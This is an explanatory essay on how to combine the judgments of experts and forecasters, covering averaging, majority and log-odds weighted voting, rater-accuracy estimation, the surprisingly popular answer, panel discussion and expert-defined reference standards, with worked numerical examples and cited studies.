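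The average forecast can be more accurate than nearly every individual forecast when some are too high and others too low. Suppose the true result is 100 and four experts predict 70, 90, 120 and 140. Their errors are 30, 10, 20 and 40, but their average of 105 is off by only 5. If all four had predicted too low, the average could not have beaten the best of them. Luck can also put one forecaster ahead of the average on a single treatment, but it is hard to stay ahead over 15 treatments.

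The 96% figure is a ranking, so it doesn't show how much averaging improved accuracy. If most forecasters were about equally good, even a small gain would put the average ahead of nearly all of them.

DellaVigna and Pope's experts were better than non-experts at predicting the size of the results, but not at ranking the treatments. Someone who only wanted to know which treatment would work best would therefore have gained little from asking academics instead of non-experts. The researchers in Wen and colleagues' study also had a ranking task. They had to choose the better of two ideas and got no credit for correctly judging that the difference would be small.

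More senior academics were no more accurate. Citations, academic rank, field and experience with the setting all failed to predict who would forecast well.

### Experts who know a little

Neuroscientists did better than chance on a task that looks similar to Wen and colleagues'. In *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024) took abstracts from the *Journal of Neuroscience* and wrote a second version of each with different results. An altered abstract might say that activity in a brain region decreased when it had increased. The 171 experts, mostly doctoral students, postdoctoral researchers and academic staff, had to pick the original.

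The experts tested by Luo and colleagues were right 63.4% of the time. Accuracy rose only to 66.2% in the fifth of answers where they rated their own expertise on the item most highly. The language models in the study averaged 81.4% by choosing whichever version was less surprising as text.

Both versions included results, so a reader could look for the one that fitted the methods better, which isn't quite forecasting. Wen and colleagues consider the task easier than their own for that reason. It still shows that experts can have useful knowledge about results they haven't seen.

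Luo and colleagues report the accuracy of individual experts, not of a vote, but the possible gain from voting can be estimated. Each expert judged nine abstracts, so each abstract had about five experts. If all abstracts were equally hard and experts erred independently, a majority of five would be right 74% of the time. A different mix of easy and hard abstracts could raise that figure slightly, but no mix would take randomly chosen panels of five above 76% if their members judged separately. Voting could therefore have closed much of the gap between the experts and the models, but not all of it.

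A much larger panel might have done better still, or worse, depending on how many abstracts misled most experts.

### What a vote throws away

Majority voting ignores how confident each forecaster is. A forecaster who thinks an event is 51% likely and one who thinks it is 99% likely both vote "yes". Five forecasters at 51% would vote "yes" unanimously, even though each is nearly undecided. Averaging their probabilities would give 51%, which preserves that uncertainty.

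Majority voting and taking the mean can also give opposite answers. Suppose three forecasters give an event probabilities of 45%, 45% and 95%. Two of the forecasts are below 50%, so the majority vote is "no", but the mean is 62%, which favours "yes". The median is 45%, which agrees with the vote. With an odd number of forecasters, the median always agrees with the vote, because it is above 50% exactly when more than half of the forecasts are.

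Whether the mean or the vote is better here depends on why the third forecaster is so confident. If that person has read a document the others haven't seen, the mean uses that information, but if the person is simply overconfident, the vote reduces the effect of that error. The same problem occurs in reverse with forecasts of 60%, 60% and 5%, where the one extreme forecast pulls the mean down to 42% while the vote remains "yes".

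A hypothetical panel shows how much accuracy can improve when forecasters' confidence is taken into account. Suppose each of three forecasters has a one in four chance of finding strong evidence on any question. With strong evidence, a forecaster is right 95% of the time and gives the chosen answer a 95% probability. Otherwise, both figures are 55%. Each forecaster is then right 65% of the time on average. If the three work independently, their majority vote is right 72% of the time, but the answer with the highest average probability is right 79% of the time.

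Now suppose the confident forecasters are right only 55% of the time, like everyone else. The vote would be right 57.5% of the time and the average 56.4%. In this example, averaging gains seven points over voting when confidence is justified and loses only one when it is meaningless. The loss is greater if the probabilities themselves matter, as when setting an insurance premium, because the average would often be far too extreme.

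Experts' confidence seems to be a useful guide to their accuracy. Luo and colleagues found that neuroscientists were right more often when they reported more confidence. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) asked experts to predict the outcomes of recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology, and to rate how predictable each outcome was without running the experiment. The experts were right about 20% of the time overall, on a mix of multiple-choice, numerical and open-ended questions. But their accuracy rose from about 5% on the outcomes they considered least predictable to about 80% on those they considered most predictable.

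Some of the information in experts' confidence is about the question rather than the expert. If every expert thinks an outcome is unpredictable, weighting their votes by confidence won't change the winning answer. But a laboratory would still benefit from knowing whether that answer has a 5% or an 80% chance of being right, which a majority vote alone doesn't show.

The average of several forecasts can be too cautious. Suppose an event starts out as likely as not, and three forecasters each find separate evidence that raises their estimate to 70%. The average is 70%, but someone with all three pieces of evidence should estimate about 93%, because each piece multiplies the odds by 7/3 and together they raise the odds to about 12.7 to 1. If all three forecasters had based their estimates on the same news story, 70% would be correct. The right combination depends on how much their evidence overlaps,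 which can't be worked out from the three estimates alone.

### More forecasters on Metaculus

Metaculus, a website where people publish probabilities for future events, has questions with hundreds of forecasters, so researchers can use it to study groups much larger than the panels used in medicine. The usual measure of accuracy there is the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25.

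In *More Is Probably More*, nikos (2023) analyzed the site's data on questions that had attracted at least 150 forecasters in the first quarter of their lifetime. For each question, nikos drew 5,000 random samples of each size, starting with five forecasters, and scored each sample's combined forecast. Comparing sizes on the same question avoids a problem with comparing different questions, where those with more forecasters may also be easier.

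Larger samples of forecasters scored better on average, and their scores varied less from one sample to the next. Most of the gain in consistency came by about 30 forecasters, but accuracy kept improving as samples grew into the hundreds. Going from 100 forecasters to 200 brought almost as large a percentage improvement as going from 20 to 40.

Simple averaging would not normally produce such a pattern. For the mean of n forecasters drawn at random from a large pool, the expected score follows from the formula for bias and noise:

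expected Brier score = (pool's average forecast − outcome)² + variance of forecasts / n

For example, suppose the pool's average forecast for an event was 70%, the individual forecasts had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, and the event happened. The first term is (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 and the variance is 0.2² = 0.04.

| Forecasters | Expected Brier score |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.1300 |
| 5 | 0.0980 |
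| 10 | 0.0940 |
| 20 | 0.0920 |
| 100 | 0.0904 |
| 200 | 0.0902 |

Combining five forecasters achieves 80% of the possible improvement. Doubling the panel from 100 to 200 adds only a tenth as much improvement as doubling it from 10 to 20.

Timing probably explains much of the difference between this calculation and the Metaculus results. Events become easier to predict as they get closer, and the site's combined forecast gives more weight to recent predictions. A larger sample is more likely to include some of the latest predictions, so it may score better because its information is newer. For this reason, nikos suspects that the analysis slightly overstates the benefit of extra forecasters. An earlier study of the site, which nikos set out to check, had concluded that a forecast from ten people was not much less reliable than one from 30.

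Metaculus forecasters can also see the site's combined forecast before they make their own, so they are not independent, as the doctors in the medical studies were. Resampling can only show the effect of adding more people like those already taking part, and a website that doubled its numbers by advertising might attract less careful forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a similar effect in a Metaculus tournament for AI forecasting programs. A team of the top ten programs was only 0.26 points per question behind ten professional human forecasters, while a team of all 274 programs was 12.08 points behind.

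### When most forecasters err in the same direction

A larger panel would not have fixed the error in recent forecasts about AI. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. The general public and *superforecasters*, people with an outstanding record of predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it.

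In August 2025, Todd predicted that AI would solve 32% of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics questions, by the end of 2026. Most other forecasters on the same panel expected less, but AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Todd also predicted that AI would score 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026. That was well above the average forecast for experts, superforecasters and the public, but AI reached 53% by the end of 2025. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion by July.

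One of the largest errors came from the largest panel, a December 2024 survey that asked more than 1,000 published AI researchers when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem. The median answer was about 2054, but in September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution, found by its AI, to a Millennium Prize problem. Another 1,000 researchers from the same conferences would probably have given nearly the same median date, because chance has little effect on the median of a group that large.

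The researchers could give a median date of 2054 and still think an earlier solution was possible. A forecaster can reasonably give an event a 10% chance and then see it happen. Todd's own estimate was a 7% chance of a solution by the end of 2027. Repeated misses in the same direction are harder to excuse, but most of these depend on how quickly AI improved in general, so they count for less than the same number of misses on unrelated subjects.

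Todd suggests a common cause. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend would last. Todd's forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one, and the new one continued. Anyone who made the same compromise from the same charts would have been wrong in the same direction. This error is bias in the sense used earlier, so averaging the forecasts would not reduce it.

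Some group forecasts of AI progress were accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports on a survey whose median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, close to the actual 40.7%. These respondents expected more progress by the end of 2025 than Todd expected by the end of 2026. But they underestimated AI performance on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, by 20 percentage points and on OSWorld, a test of simple computer use, by about 13. Todd also notes that most forecasters have so far been right to expect no large effects on economic output or employment.

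The differences between groups suggest that a mixed panel might have done better than a larger one. Todd found that the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, so their errors would have partly cancelled those of the superforecasters. Suppose that superforecasters expect a milestone in five years, company leaders expect it in one, and it arrives in two. Averaging one forecast of each kind gives three years, which is a year late. Adding 100 more superforecasters would move the average back to almost five. However, nobody could have been sure in advance that the errors would cancel, and choosing forecasters by their past record would have favoured the superforecasters.

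## Can weighting, selection or discussion beat an equal vote?

An equal vote gives every panel member the same influence, regardless of their record. Statisticians have worked out how much more a good rater's vote should count, but the calculation requires knowing each rater's accuracy, which few panels do.

### The best weights

Suppose three independent raters answer a yes-or-no question. One is right 90% of the time and the other two are right 60% of the time. The best rater says yes and the others say no, so an equal vote gives "no". If the true answer is yes, this split has a probability of 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144. If the true answer is no, its probability is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036. If both answers were equally likely before the vote, yes is now four times as likely as no, so the panel should follow the best rater.

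Each vote multiplies the odds of the chosen answer by p / (1 − p), where p is the rater's accuracy. Logarithms turn this multiplication into addition, so a weighted vote can do the same calculation:

weight = log(p / (1 − p))

Nitzan and Paroush (1982) showed in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* that when independent raters choose between two equally likely options, no rule is more accurate than weighting each vote by ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the rater's accuracy. If one rater is 90% accurate and two are 60% accurate, the best rater has a weight of 2.20 and the others have 0.41 each. It would take six raters with 60% accuracy to outvote the best one, so the weighted vote always follows that rater and is right 90% of the time, compared with 79.2% for an equal vote.

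In that panel, weighting only means following the best member, but in a larger panel a weighted vote can be more accurate than both the best member and an equal vote. *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies* (Shapley and Grofman, 1984) gives the example of five raters with accuracies of 90%, 90%, 60%, 60% and 60%. An equal vote is right 87.7% of the time, one of the best raters alone 90%, and the weighted vote 92.7%. Under the weighted vote, the two best raters decide the outcome when they agree, and the majority of the other three decides it when they don't.

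The best weights often produce the same decisions as an equal vote. With three raters who all beat chance, an equal vote is optimal unless the best rater's odds of being right exceed the product of the other two raters' odds. That is why the majority beat the best member in the earlier panel with accuracies of 80%, 75% and 70% (odds of 4 against a product of 7) but not in the one with 90%, 70% and 65% (9 against 4.3). Small changes in accuracy can change which rule is best. Shapley and Grofman show that the best rater should decide alone in a panel with accuracies of 70%, 60% and 55%, but that raising the weakest member to 65% makes an equal vote optimal.

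The formula needs adjusting when one answer is more common. If 90% of lesions are benign, "benign" should start with a weight of 2.20, as if a rater with 90% accuracy had already voted for it. A rater's "yes" and "no" can also need different weights. A doctor with a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 60% flags 40% of healthy patients, so a "diseased" vote multiplies the odds of disease by only 0.95 / 0.40, or about 2.4. A "healthy" vote multiplies the odds of health by 0.60 / 0.05, or 12.

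Shared errors are a bigger problem. Suppose two raters always give the same answer and are right 70% of the time, while a third, independent rater is right 80% of the time. The formula gives the pair a combined weight of 1.69 and the third rater 1.39, so the pair always outvotes the third and the panel is right 70% of the time. Counting the pair as one rater would raise that to 80%. For real panels, Shapley and Grofman similarly suggest grouping raters whose errors are related into blocs, finding the best rule within each bloc, and then weighting the blocs.

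### Weights based on a short test

A rater whose accuracy is below 50% gets a negative weight, so the panel counts their vote for the opposite answer. If the rater is right only 40% of the time, this is correct, because the reversed answers are right 60% of the time. But a short test can easily put a useful rater below 50%. Someone who is right 60% of the time has a 17% chance of getting four or fewer right on a ten-item test. In a panel of ten such people, there is an 84% chance that at least one would get a negative weight. A test of 40 items lowers the risk for each rater to about 7%, and a test of 100 items to under 2%.

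Reversing a low scorer's votes is risky even if the score isn't due to bad luck. The test may have contained unusually misleading items, like the cases in which most British GPs missed the diagnosis, and the reversed votes would then be wrong on ordinary items. With more than two options, it also isn't clear how to reverse a vote. If a journal editor scores below chance when choosing among four tiers, the editor's choice is a poor guess, but we don't know which of the other three tiers is right. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Stability of Weighted Majority Voting under Estimated Weights*, recommend ignoring raters who score below 50%, because if the panel reversed their votes, a dishonest rater could mislead it by voting for the correct answer.

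Perfect scores cause the opposite problem. A rater who gets five out of five has an estimated accuracy of 100%, and therefore an infinite weight. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, analyse a smoothed weight that avoids this. If a rater got k items right out of m, a simple version is:

weight = log((k + 1) / (m − k + 1))

Adding one imaginary right answer and one imaginary wrong answer to each rater's record gives a weight of 1.79 for five out of five and 3.93 for 50 out of 50. The panel's organiser can also choose the imaginary answers to reflect existing beliefs about the raters. For experts who are usually right about 60% of the time, the organiser could add six right and four wrong answers. A rater with four out of ten would then have a weight of zero instead of a negative weight.

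Berend and Kontorovich compared these rules in simulations with five raters. When they drew the raters' accuracies at random between 0% and 100%, the unsmoothed weights needed about 60 test items per rater to beat a cruder rule that sets each rater's weight at their score minus 50%. In a panel designed to show the cruder rule at its worst, about 13 items were enough. The smoothed weights did best throughout the first simulation, while an equal vote was right only half the time because half of the raters were worse than guessing. The simulation is therefore weak evidence of how much weighting would improve a panel of competent experts.

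Moderate errors in the weights are often harmless, since many sets of weights produce the same winner. Bai and colleagues prove that the vote loses little accuracy if the estimates of the raters' accuracy are right on average. They also find that overestimating a rater usually does more harm than underestimating one, which is another reason to pull high scores towards 50%. If raters are chosen because they came top of a test, their estimates will be too high on average, because some of them were lucky.

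### Estimating accuracy without a reference standard

Panels often have no reference standard against which to test their members. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each rater's error rates without one, using medical records in which the patient's true response was unknown. The method works because accurate raters agree with each other more often than inaccurate ones do.

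The simplest case shows why. If two raters err independently and are equally accurate whether the true answer is yes or no, then:

2 × agreement − 1 = (2p₁ − 1) × (2p₂ − 1)

In the panel with accuracies of 90%, 60% and 60%, the best rater agrees with each of the others on 58% of items, and those two agree with each other on 52%. Doubling each agreement rate and subtracting 1 gives 0.16, 0.16 and 0.04. Multiplying the two values that involve the best rater and dividing by the third gives 0.16 × 0.16 / 0.04 = 0.64, which is the square of 2p − 1, where p is that rater's accuracy. So 2p − 1 is 0.8, which gives an accuracy of 90% from agreement alone. However, accuracies of 10%, 40% and 40% would produce the same agreement rates, so the method has to assume that raters are mostly better than chance.

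Raykar, Yu and colleagues (2010), in *Learning From Crowds*, describe a version for larger panels, which allows each rater to have a different sensitivity and specificity:

1. For each item, take the share of raters who said yes as the provisional probability that the true answer is yes.
2. Score every rater against these provisional answers to estimate their sensitivity and specificity, and estimate how common "yes" is.
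3. Recalculate each item's probability, giving more weight to the raters who scored well.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Suppose three raters say yes to an item and two say no, so the provisional probability of "yes" is 60%. If the estimated accuracy from step 2 is 90% for the two who said no and 60% for the other three, that probability falls to 4%, assuming both answers are equally common. The new probabilities then change the raters' estimated accuracy, and the steps repeat. The procedure can settle on a solution that isn't the best available, so Raykar and colleagues advise running it from several starting points.

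The method fails badly when most raters share an error. If the two weaker raters in the three-person panel had trained together, each might still be right 60% of the time but agree with the other on 90% of items. The equations above would then estimate their accuracy at 95% each and the best rater's at 59%. When the two agreed against the best rater, the method would give their answer a probability of over 99%, although they would be right only 15% of the time. The weighted vote would be right on 64% of items, the same as an equal vote, while following the best rater alone would be right on 90%.

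Raykar and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption of independent errors is not true in general, since almost every radiologist spots an advanced cancer. They first simulated five radiologists, two good and three only slightly better than guessing, who judged 2,115 regions of real mammograms. They measured success by the share of cancer–benign pairs in which the cancer received the higher score. Their method reached 0.991, compared with 0.962 for scoring regions by their share of cancer votes. With one good radiologist and seven weak ones, the figures were 0.967 and 0.872. But the simulated radiologists erred independently, as the method assumes, and the method also used 27 measurements of each region.

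With four real radiologists and 75 biopsy-confirmed breast lesions, the figures were 0.944 and 0.937. The 28 malignant and 47 benign lesions make 1,316 pairs of one malignant and one benign lesion, so the difference amounts to about nine pairs. The method did better than the majority vote at choosing the exact step on the radiologists' five-step scale. It chose "benign" for 70% of the benign lesions, compared with 59% for the majority vote, and the top step for 54% of the malignant ones, compared with 46%. It also beat majority voting on 800 language questions answered by 164 paid online workers. Online workers probably differ more in skill and effort than radiologists do, so there is more to gain from identifying the good ones.

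### Choosing a few good raters

A panel can also use only its best members' judgments instead of calculating weights. *The Wisdom of Select Crowds* (Mannes, Soll and Larrick, 2014) tested this by ranking judges on a sign of ability, such as accuracy on several recent questions, and averaging the numerical estimates of the top five. In simulations and 90 existing data sets, the top-five average was accurate in a wide range of settings, whereas the full average and the best single judge each did well in some and poorly in others. Soll explains in Duke Fuqua's *Are Crowds Wiser Than Individuals?* that the strategy is meant for groups of perhaps 30 to 100 people.

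A hypothetical group of 20 forecasters shows when selection helps. Five are good, with a typical error of 10 units, and 15 are poor, with a typical error of 20.

| Forecasts averaged | Typical error if errors are independent | Typical error if errors correlate at 0.3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One good forecaster | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| The five good forecasters | 4.5 | 6.6 |
| Five chosen at random | 8.1 | 11.8 |
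| All 20 | 4.0 | 10.2 |

If errors are independent, the full group is slightly better than the five good forecasters, because even poor forecasters help cancel errors. If errors are correlated, the poor forecasters mostly add their own larger shared error, and the full group does no better than one good member. Selection also depends on how well past scores reflect skill. If those scores were pure luck, choosing the top five would be the same as choosing five at random, which in both columns is worse than averaging everyone.

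Huang, Broomell and Golman note in *Getting More Wisdom from the Crowd* that a decision-maker can also give better judges larger weights if their accuracy is known and stable. Keeping the top five judges and weighting them equally is less sensitive to errors in estimated accuracy, because a judge who gets into the top five by luck has only a fifth of the influence. With log-odds weights, that judge could dominate the vote.

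When there are no records of raters' past accuracy, it may still be possible to identify the good ones by how often they agree with the others. Kurvers, Herzog and colleagues (2019), in *How to detect high-performing individuals and groups*, used mathematical arguments and data on cancer diagnosis, geopolitical forecasting and general knowledge to show that people whose yes-or-no decisions are more similar to others' tend to be more accurate. The agreement formula above explains why. If the other members of a panel are right 75% of the time on average, an independent rater with 90% accuracy will agree with them on 70% of items, and one with 60% accuracy will agree on 55%.

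If the others' average accuracy is below 50%, the ranking reverses, and the raters who agree most with the others are the least accurate. Shared training also distorts the ranking. In the example of the two raters who trained together, each agrees with the other members on 74% of items on average, while the third rater, who is far more accurate, agrees on 58%.

### The surprisingly popular answer

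When most people are wrong about a question, the few who know the answer often also know that others will get it wrong. Prelec, Seung and McCoy, in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (2017), used this to find correct minority answers. They asked people to answer a question and predict how others would answer, then chose the answer that was more popular than predicted.

One test question was whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Many people say yes because Philadelphia is large and famous, but the capital is Harrisburg. Suppose 65% say yes, and they expect 80% of people to agree with them. The other 35% know about Harrisburg but expect most people not to, so they predict that 70% will say yes. The average prediction for "yes" is 0.65 × 80 + 0.35 × 70 = 76.5%, which leaves 23.5% for "no". Since 35% actually say no, "no" is surprisingly popular, meaning more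 popular than predicted, and the method correctly picks it. Weighting votes by confidence might not have helped, because people can be just as sure of the wrong capital.

Across tests that included state capitals, general knowledge, art prices and dermatologists' diagnoses, the rule made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. This reduction is relative, so a panel that was wrong on 30% of items would be wrong on about 24%. The rule works only if a minority of raters know the answer and have some idea why others don't. It should do little for forecasts of research results if no such minority exists, and nothing for an error that everyone makes. Every rater must also make an extra prediction for every item.

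### Mean or median

A panel can combine scores or ordered categories in more ways than it can combine votes. The mean minimises the average squared distance from the panel's scores, the median minimises the average distance, and the most common answer exactly matches the most scores. If five reviewers score a proposal 4, 4, 4, 4 and 1, the mean is 3.4 and the median is 4. As with forecasts, the median limits the influence of one extreme opinion, whether or not that opinion is justified.

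When errors follow a bell curve, a large panel needs about 57% more raters for its median to be as precise as its mean. The median also produces many ties on short rating scales. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had an AI model rate each draft research proposal five times, then took the median rating and used the mean to break ties. They think other methods would quite likely work better.

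The mean can also recover information from raters who avoid the ends of a scale, as the journal editors did. Suppose four of 12 raters call one pitch "exceptional" and eight call it "strong", while nine call another "strong" and three call it "fair". A plurality vote puts both in the "strong" tier. Scoring the tiers from 4 down to 1 gives means of 3.33 and 2.75. If the organisers know that a quarter of the pitches belong in the top tier, they can fill it with the pitches with the highest means, even if "exceptional" is never the most common rating.

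### Discussion among AI safety researchers

The rules so far combine judgments that people made alone, but raters can change their minds after talking. Baig, Joren and Benton tested this with ten AI safety researchers with six months to four years of experience. The researchers judged 135 research proposals written by an AI model, three for each of 45 prompts. Four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5 and rated their confidence for each prompt as weak, medium or strong. They worked alone for 90 minutes on each set of five prompts, then discussed their disagreements in pairs for 60 minutes and revised their scores.

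Each prompt had two separate pairs of researchers, so Baig and colleagues could compare a researcher's preferences with those of the other pair, who had not taken part in the same discussion. They needed this comparison because people who have just talked to each other usually agree more, whether or not talking improved their judgment. The table shows how often researchers agreed with the other pair about which of two proposals for the same prompt was better. Guessing would give 50%. The number of comparisons, excluding ties, is in brackets.

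| Researcher's confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weak | 56% (109) | 46% (91) |
| Medium | 49% (149) | 42% (136) |
| Strong | 59% (70) | 68% (58) |
| All | 53% (328) | 49% (285) |

Baig and colleagues emphasise that agreement rose from 53% for all judgments before discussion to 68% for strongly confident judgments afterwards. Six points of that rise come from counting only the strongly confident judgments, for which agreement was already 59% before discussion. Discussion accounts for the other nine. Across all judgments, discussion lowered agreement by four points.

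The effect of discussion alone is uncertain. If the comparisons were independent, the nine-point rise and the four-point fall would each be only about one standard error. The true uncertainty is larger because the same few researchers and proposals recur across comparisons. The effect of filtering after discussion is much clearer. Strongly confident judgments matched the other pair 68% of the time, compared with about 44% for the rest, a gap of roughly 3.5 standard errors by the same rough calculation.

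One explanation is that discussion improved researchers' confidence ratings more than their preferences, both of which they could revise. If someone who was confident but mistaken became less sure after talking to a colleague, their judgment would move from the "strong" row to a lower one. Agreement would then rise among the strong judgments and fall among the others, as it did, even if nobody's preference improved.

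Baig and colleagues argue that discussion added information. They averaged the scores that each strongly confident researcher and their discussion partner gave before the discussion. Agreement was 57%, no better than the 59% for the researcher alone. But the 57% comes from only 44 comparisons, so its difference from the 68% after discussion could also be chance. One researcher accounted for 30 of the 58 strong comparisons after discussion and had an agreement rate of 62%, compared with 75% for the other six researchers on the remaining 28.

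The recorded conversations suggest that discussion can resolve some disagreements but not most. An AI model sorted 129 disagreements by their main cause. In 17%, one researcher had misread the proposal; in 6%, both found the text confusing; and in 9%, one didn't know about relevant earlier work. A colleague can often correct such problems quickly. In 23%, the researchers had different expectations about how AI systems or techniques would behave, and in 21%, they differed on how to weigh importance, novelty and feasibility.

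Among strongly confident judgments made after discussion, agreement rose to 83% when the two scores had to differ by at least two points, but that figure comes from only 18 comparisons. Filters like these suit Baig and colleagues, who wanted clear examples for testing AI models. A funder who must decide on every application can't discard the four fifths of comparisons on which nobody is confident, but it could use confidence to decide which applications need more reviewers.

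### Discussion in grant panels

Grant panels provide a larger test of discussion without a confidence filter. In *Panel discussion does not improve reliability of peer review for medical research grant proposals* (2012), Fogelholm and colleagues had two Finnish panels review the same 65 applications. The panels' scores after discussion agreed with a kappa of 0.23. The averages of their reviewers' scores from before the meetings agreed equally well, so discussion did not make the outcome more repeatable. *What do we know about grant peer review in the health sciences?* includes the result among several similarly low figures for single reviewers.

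Discussion changes some funding decisions. *An Analysis of Preliminary and Post-Discussion Priority Scores for Grant Applications* (Martin, Kopstein and Janice, 2010) found that discussion had an important practical effect on more than 13% of applications to the NIH. *Grant reviewer perceptions of the quality, effectiveness, and influence of panel discussion* cites estimates that discussion moves 10–13% of proposals across the funding line. These figures don't measure whether the new decisions are better.

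Closer agreement within a panel after discussion is a poor sign that its score has improved. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* cites studies in which discussion brought a panel's members closer together without making the final score more reliable. Pier and colleagues, in *Your comments are meaner than your score* (2017), found that members of four mock NIH panels agreed more with each other after discussion, but the panels agreed less with one another. This can happen when a persuasive member raises the scores in one panel and a different persuasive member lowers them in another.

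Adding independent opinions has a better record. *What works for peer review and decision-making in research funding* describes a randomised trial by Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council in which scoring fellowship applications with two independent panels made funding decisions more reliable.

Discussion works better on factual questions, where one person may know something that the others will recognise as right. In an experiment by Navajas and colleagues, 5,180 people estimated quantities, first alone and then in groups of five. Stafford reports, in *How to outsmart a crowd of 5000 people in 4 minutes*, that the average individual guess for the number of Roman emperors was 19.5, when the true figure was 134. Someone in the crowd probably knew better, but one informed guess barely changes an average of thousands, while a group of five can hear it and adopt it. The average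 of four groups' agreed answers was more accurate than the average of all the individual guesses. The groups did not talk to each other, so their remaining errors could still partly cancel.

### Results on new items

Weights and selections based on reviewers' past records need to be tested on new items. The surprisingly popular rule and the Dawid and Skene method combine votes without using correct answers, so scoring their results against a reference standard is already a fair test.

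| Rule | Result compared with an equal vote or average | When it is likely to win |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best rater by past record | Won on new spinal images only when three raters' Youden's indices differed by more than 0.17 on average | One rater is much better than the rest |
| Log-odds weights | Won in simulations, most reliably when smoothed | Accuracies differ widely and test records are long |
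| Weights without a reference standard | Won slightly with four radiologists and also with online workers | Most raters beat chance and their errors are nearly independent |
| Top five by past record | More dependable than the full average across 90 data sets | The group is large, skill varies and past scores predict future ones |
| Surprisingly popular answer | 21.3% fewer errors | An informed minority can predict the majority's mistake |
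| Discussion | No more reliable for grants, more accurate for factual estimates | Someone can show the others that they are wrong |

A panel with its own records can set weights on half of its past items and compare the weighted and equal votes on the other half, but the comparison needs many items. Suppose the two votes give different answers on 10% of items, and the weighted vote is right on 65% of those. Weighting then adds three percentage points of accuracy, and the panel would need about 440 items in the second half for that gain to be two standard errors above zero.

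## What if the reference standard comes from experts too?

A panel that tests its weights on past items needs the right answers to those items, and those answers often come from other experts. When a rater disagrees with such a standard, either the rater or the standard may be wrong.

### From outcomes to opinions

Reference standards differ in how much they depend on expert opinion. This table starts with the most independent.

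| Reference standard | Example | Where expert opinion can enter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Later outcome | A forecast event happens or doesn't | Decisions based on expert advice can change the outcome |
| Biopsy | Tissue from a lump seen on a mammogram | A pathologist has to interpret the tissue |
| Institutional decision | A journal accepts a paper | Reviewers and editors make the decision |
| Expert panel | Three specialists agree on a diagnosis | The standard is expert opinion |

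The order is only a rough guide, because independence also depends on who is being tested. A biopsy is a good check on radiologists, since the pathologist looks at different evidence and will probably make different mistakes, but it is a much weaker check on another pathologist looking at the same slide. Outcomes are also sometimes unknown. For example, if a surgeon removes a suspicious mole, nobody finds out whether it would have spread.

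### How errors in the standard change a score

Suppose a rater answers yes-or-no questions with accuracy a, the standard is right on a share r of them, and their errors are unrelated. The rater matches the standard when both are right or both are wrong:

measured accuracy = a × r + (1 − a) × (1 − r)

Suppose a rater and the reference standard each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 90% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. The rater scores 82%, because the two agree when both are right (81%) or both are wrong (1%). A perfect rater would score only 90%, and someone who guesses would still score 50%. Unrelated errors in the standard therefore pull scores towards chance but can't push a good rater below it.

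The formula can also be written as:

measured accuracy − 0.5 = (2r − 1) × (a − 0.5)

When r is 0.9, the measured gap between a panel's accuracy and chance is a fifth smaller than the true gap, and the measured benefit of voting shrinks by the same proportion. A panel that raises accuracy from 80% to 90% will seem to raise it from 74% to 82%. If a growing panel's true accuracy approached 100%, its measured accuracy would level off at 90%, and researchers might wrongly conclude that extra raters had stopped helping.

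Shared errors have the opposite effect. Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels*, consider a program that scores 90% against a standard that is itself 90% accurate. The program could be perfect, or it could be only 80% accurate if it repeats all of the standard's mistakes and makes as many of its own. Its true accuracy depends on which items each gets wrong, so knowing the standard's error rate isn't enough to determine it. Similarly, the rater who scored 82% above could have a true accuracy anywhere between 72% and 92%.

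Panels are especially vulnerable to this problem. In the earlier example with easy and hard items, a very large panel was right on only 60% of items because most raters got the hard ones wrong. If the standard were the majority vote of another very large panel from the same pool, the first panel would score 100%.

### Diagnosis by panel

Medical researchers often use expert panels when no single test can settle a diagnosis. Bertens, Broekhuizen and colleagues (2013), in *Use of Expert Panels to Define the Reference Standard in Diagnostic Research*, reviewed 81 studies that did so, most often in psychiatry. Of the 63 that gave the panel's size, 46% used two experts and 29% used three. The experts decided together in 51 studies, and the researchers combined separate judgments in 17. The published reports left out key details of the method in 83% of the studies. Only 17 studies gave a figure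 for how reproducible the diagnoses were, and ten compared the panel's diagnoses with those made another way.

*Expert panel as reference standard procedure in diagnostic accuracy studies* (Kellerhuis, Jenniskens and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 318 studies from the following decade. Nearly half used three experts per case. Experts judged separately in 33% of the studies and discussed every case in 27%. In 11% they discussed only the cases on which they disagreed, and in 8% another expert broke the tie. The method was unclear in about a fifth.

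Three experts may be too few for a reliable reference standard. If each is right 85% of the time and their errors are independent, their majority is right 94% of the time, so a perfect test would appear to be wrong in 6% of patients. Shared errors would probably make the panel less accurate. Kellerhuis and colleagues say that the effect of panel size on a panel's performance remains a key open question.

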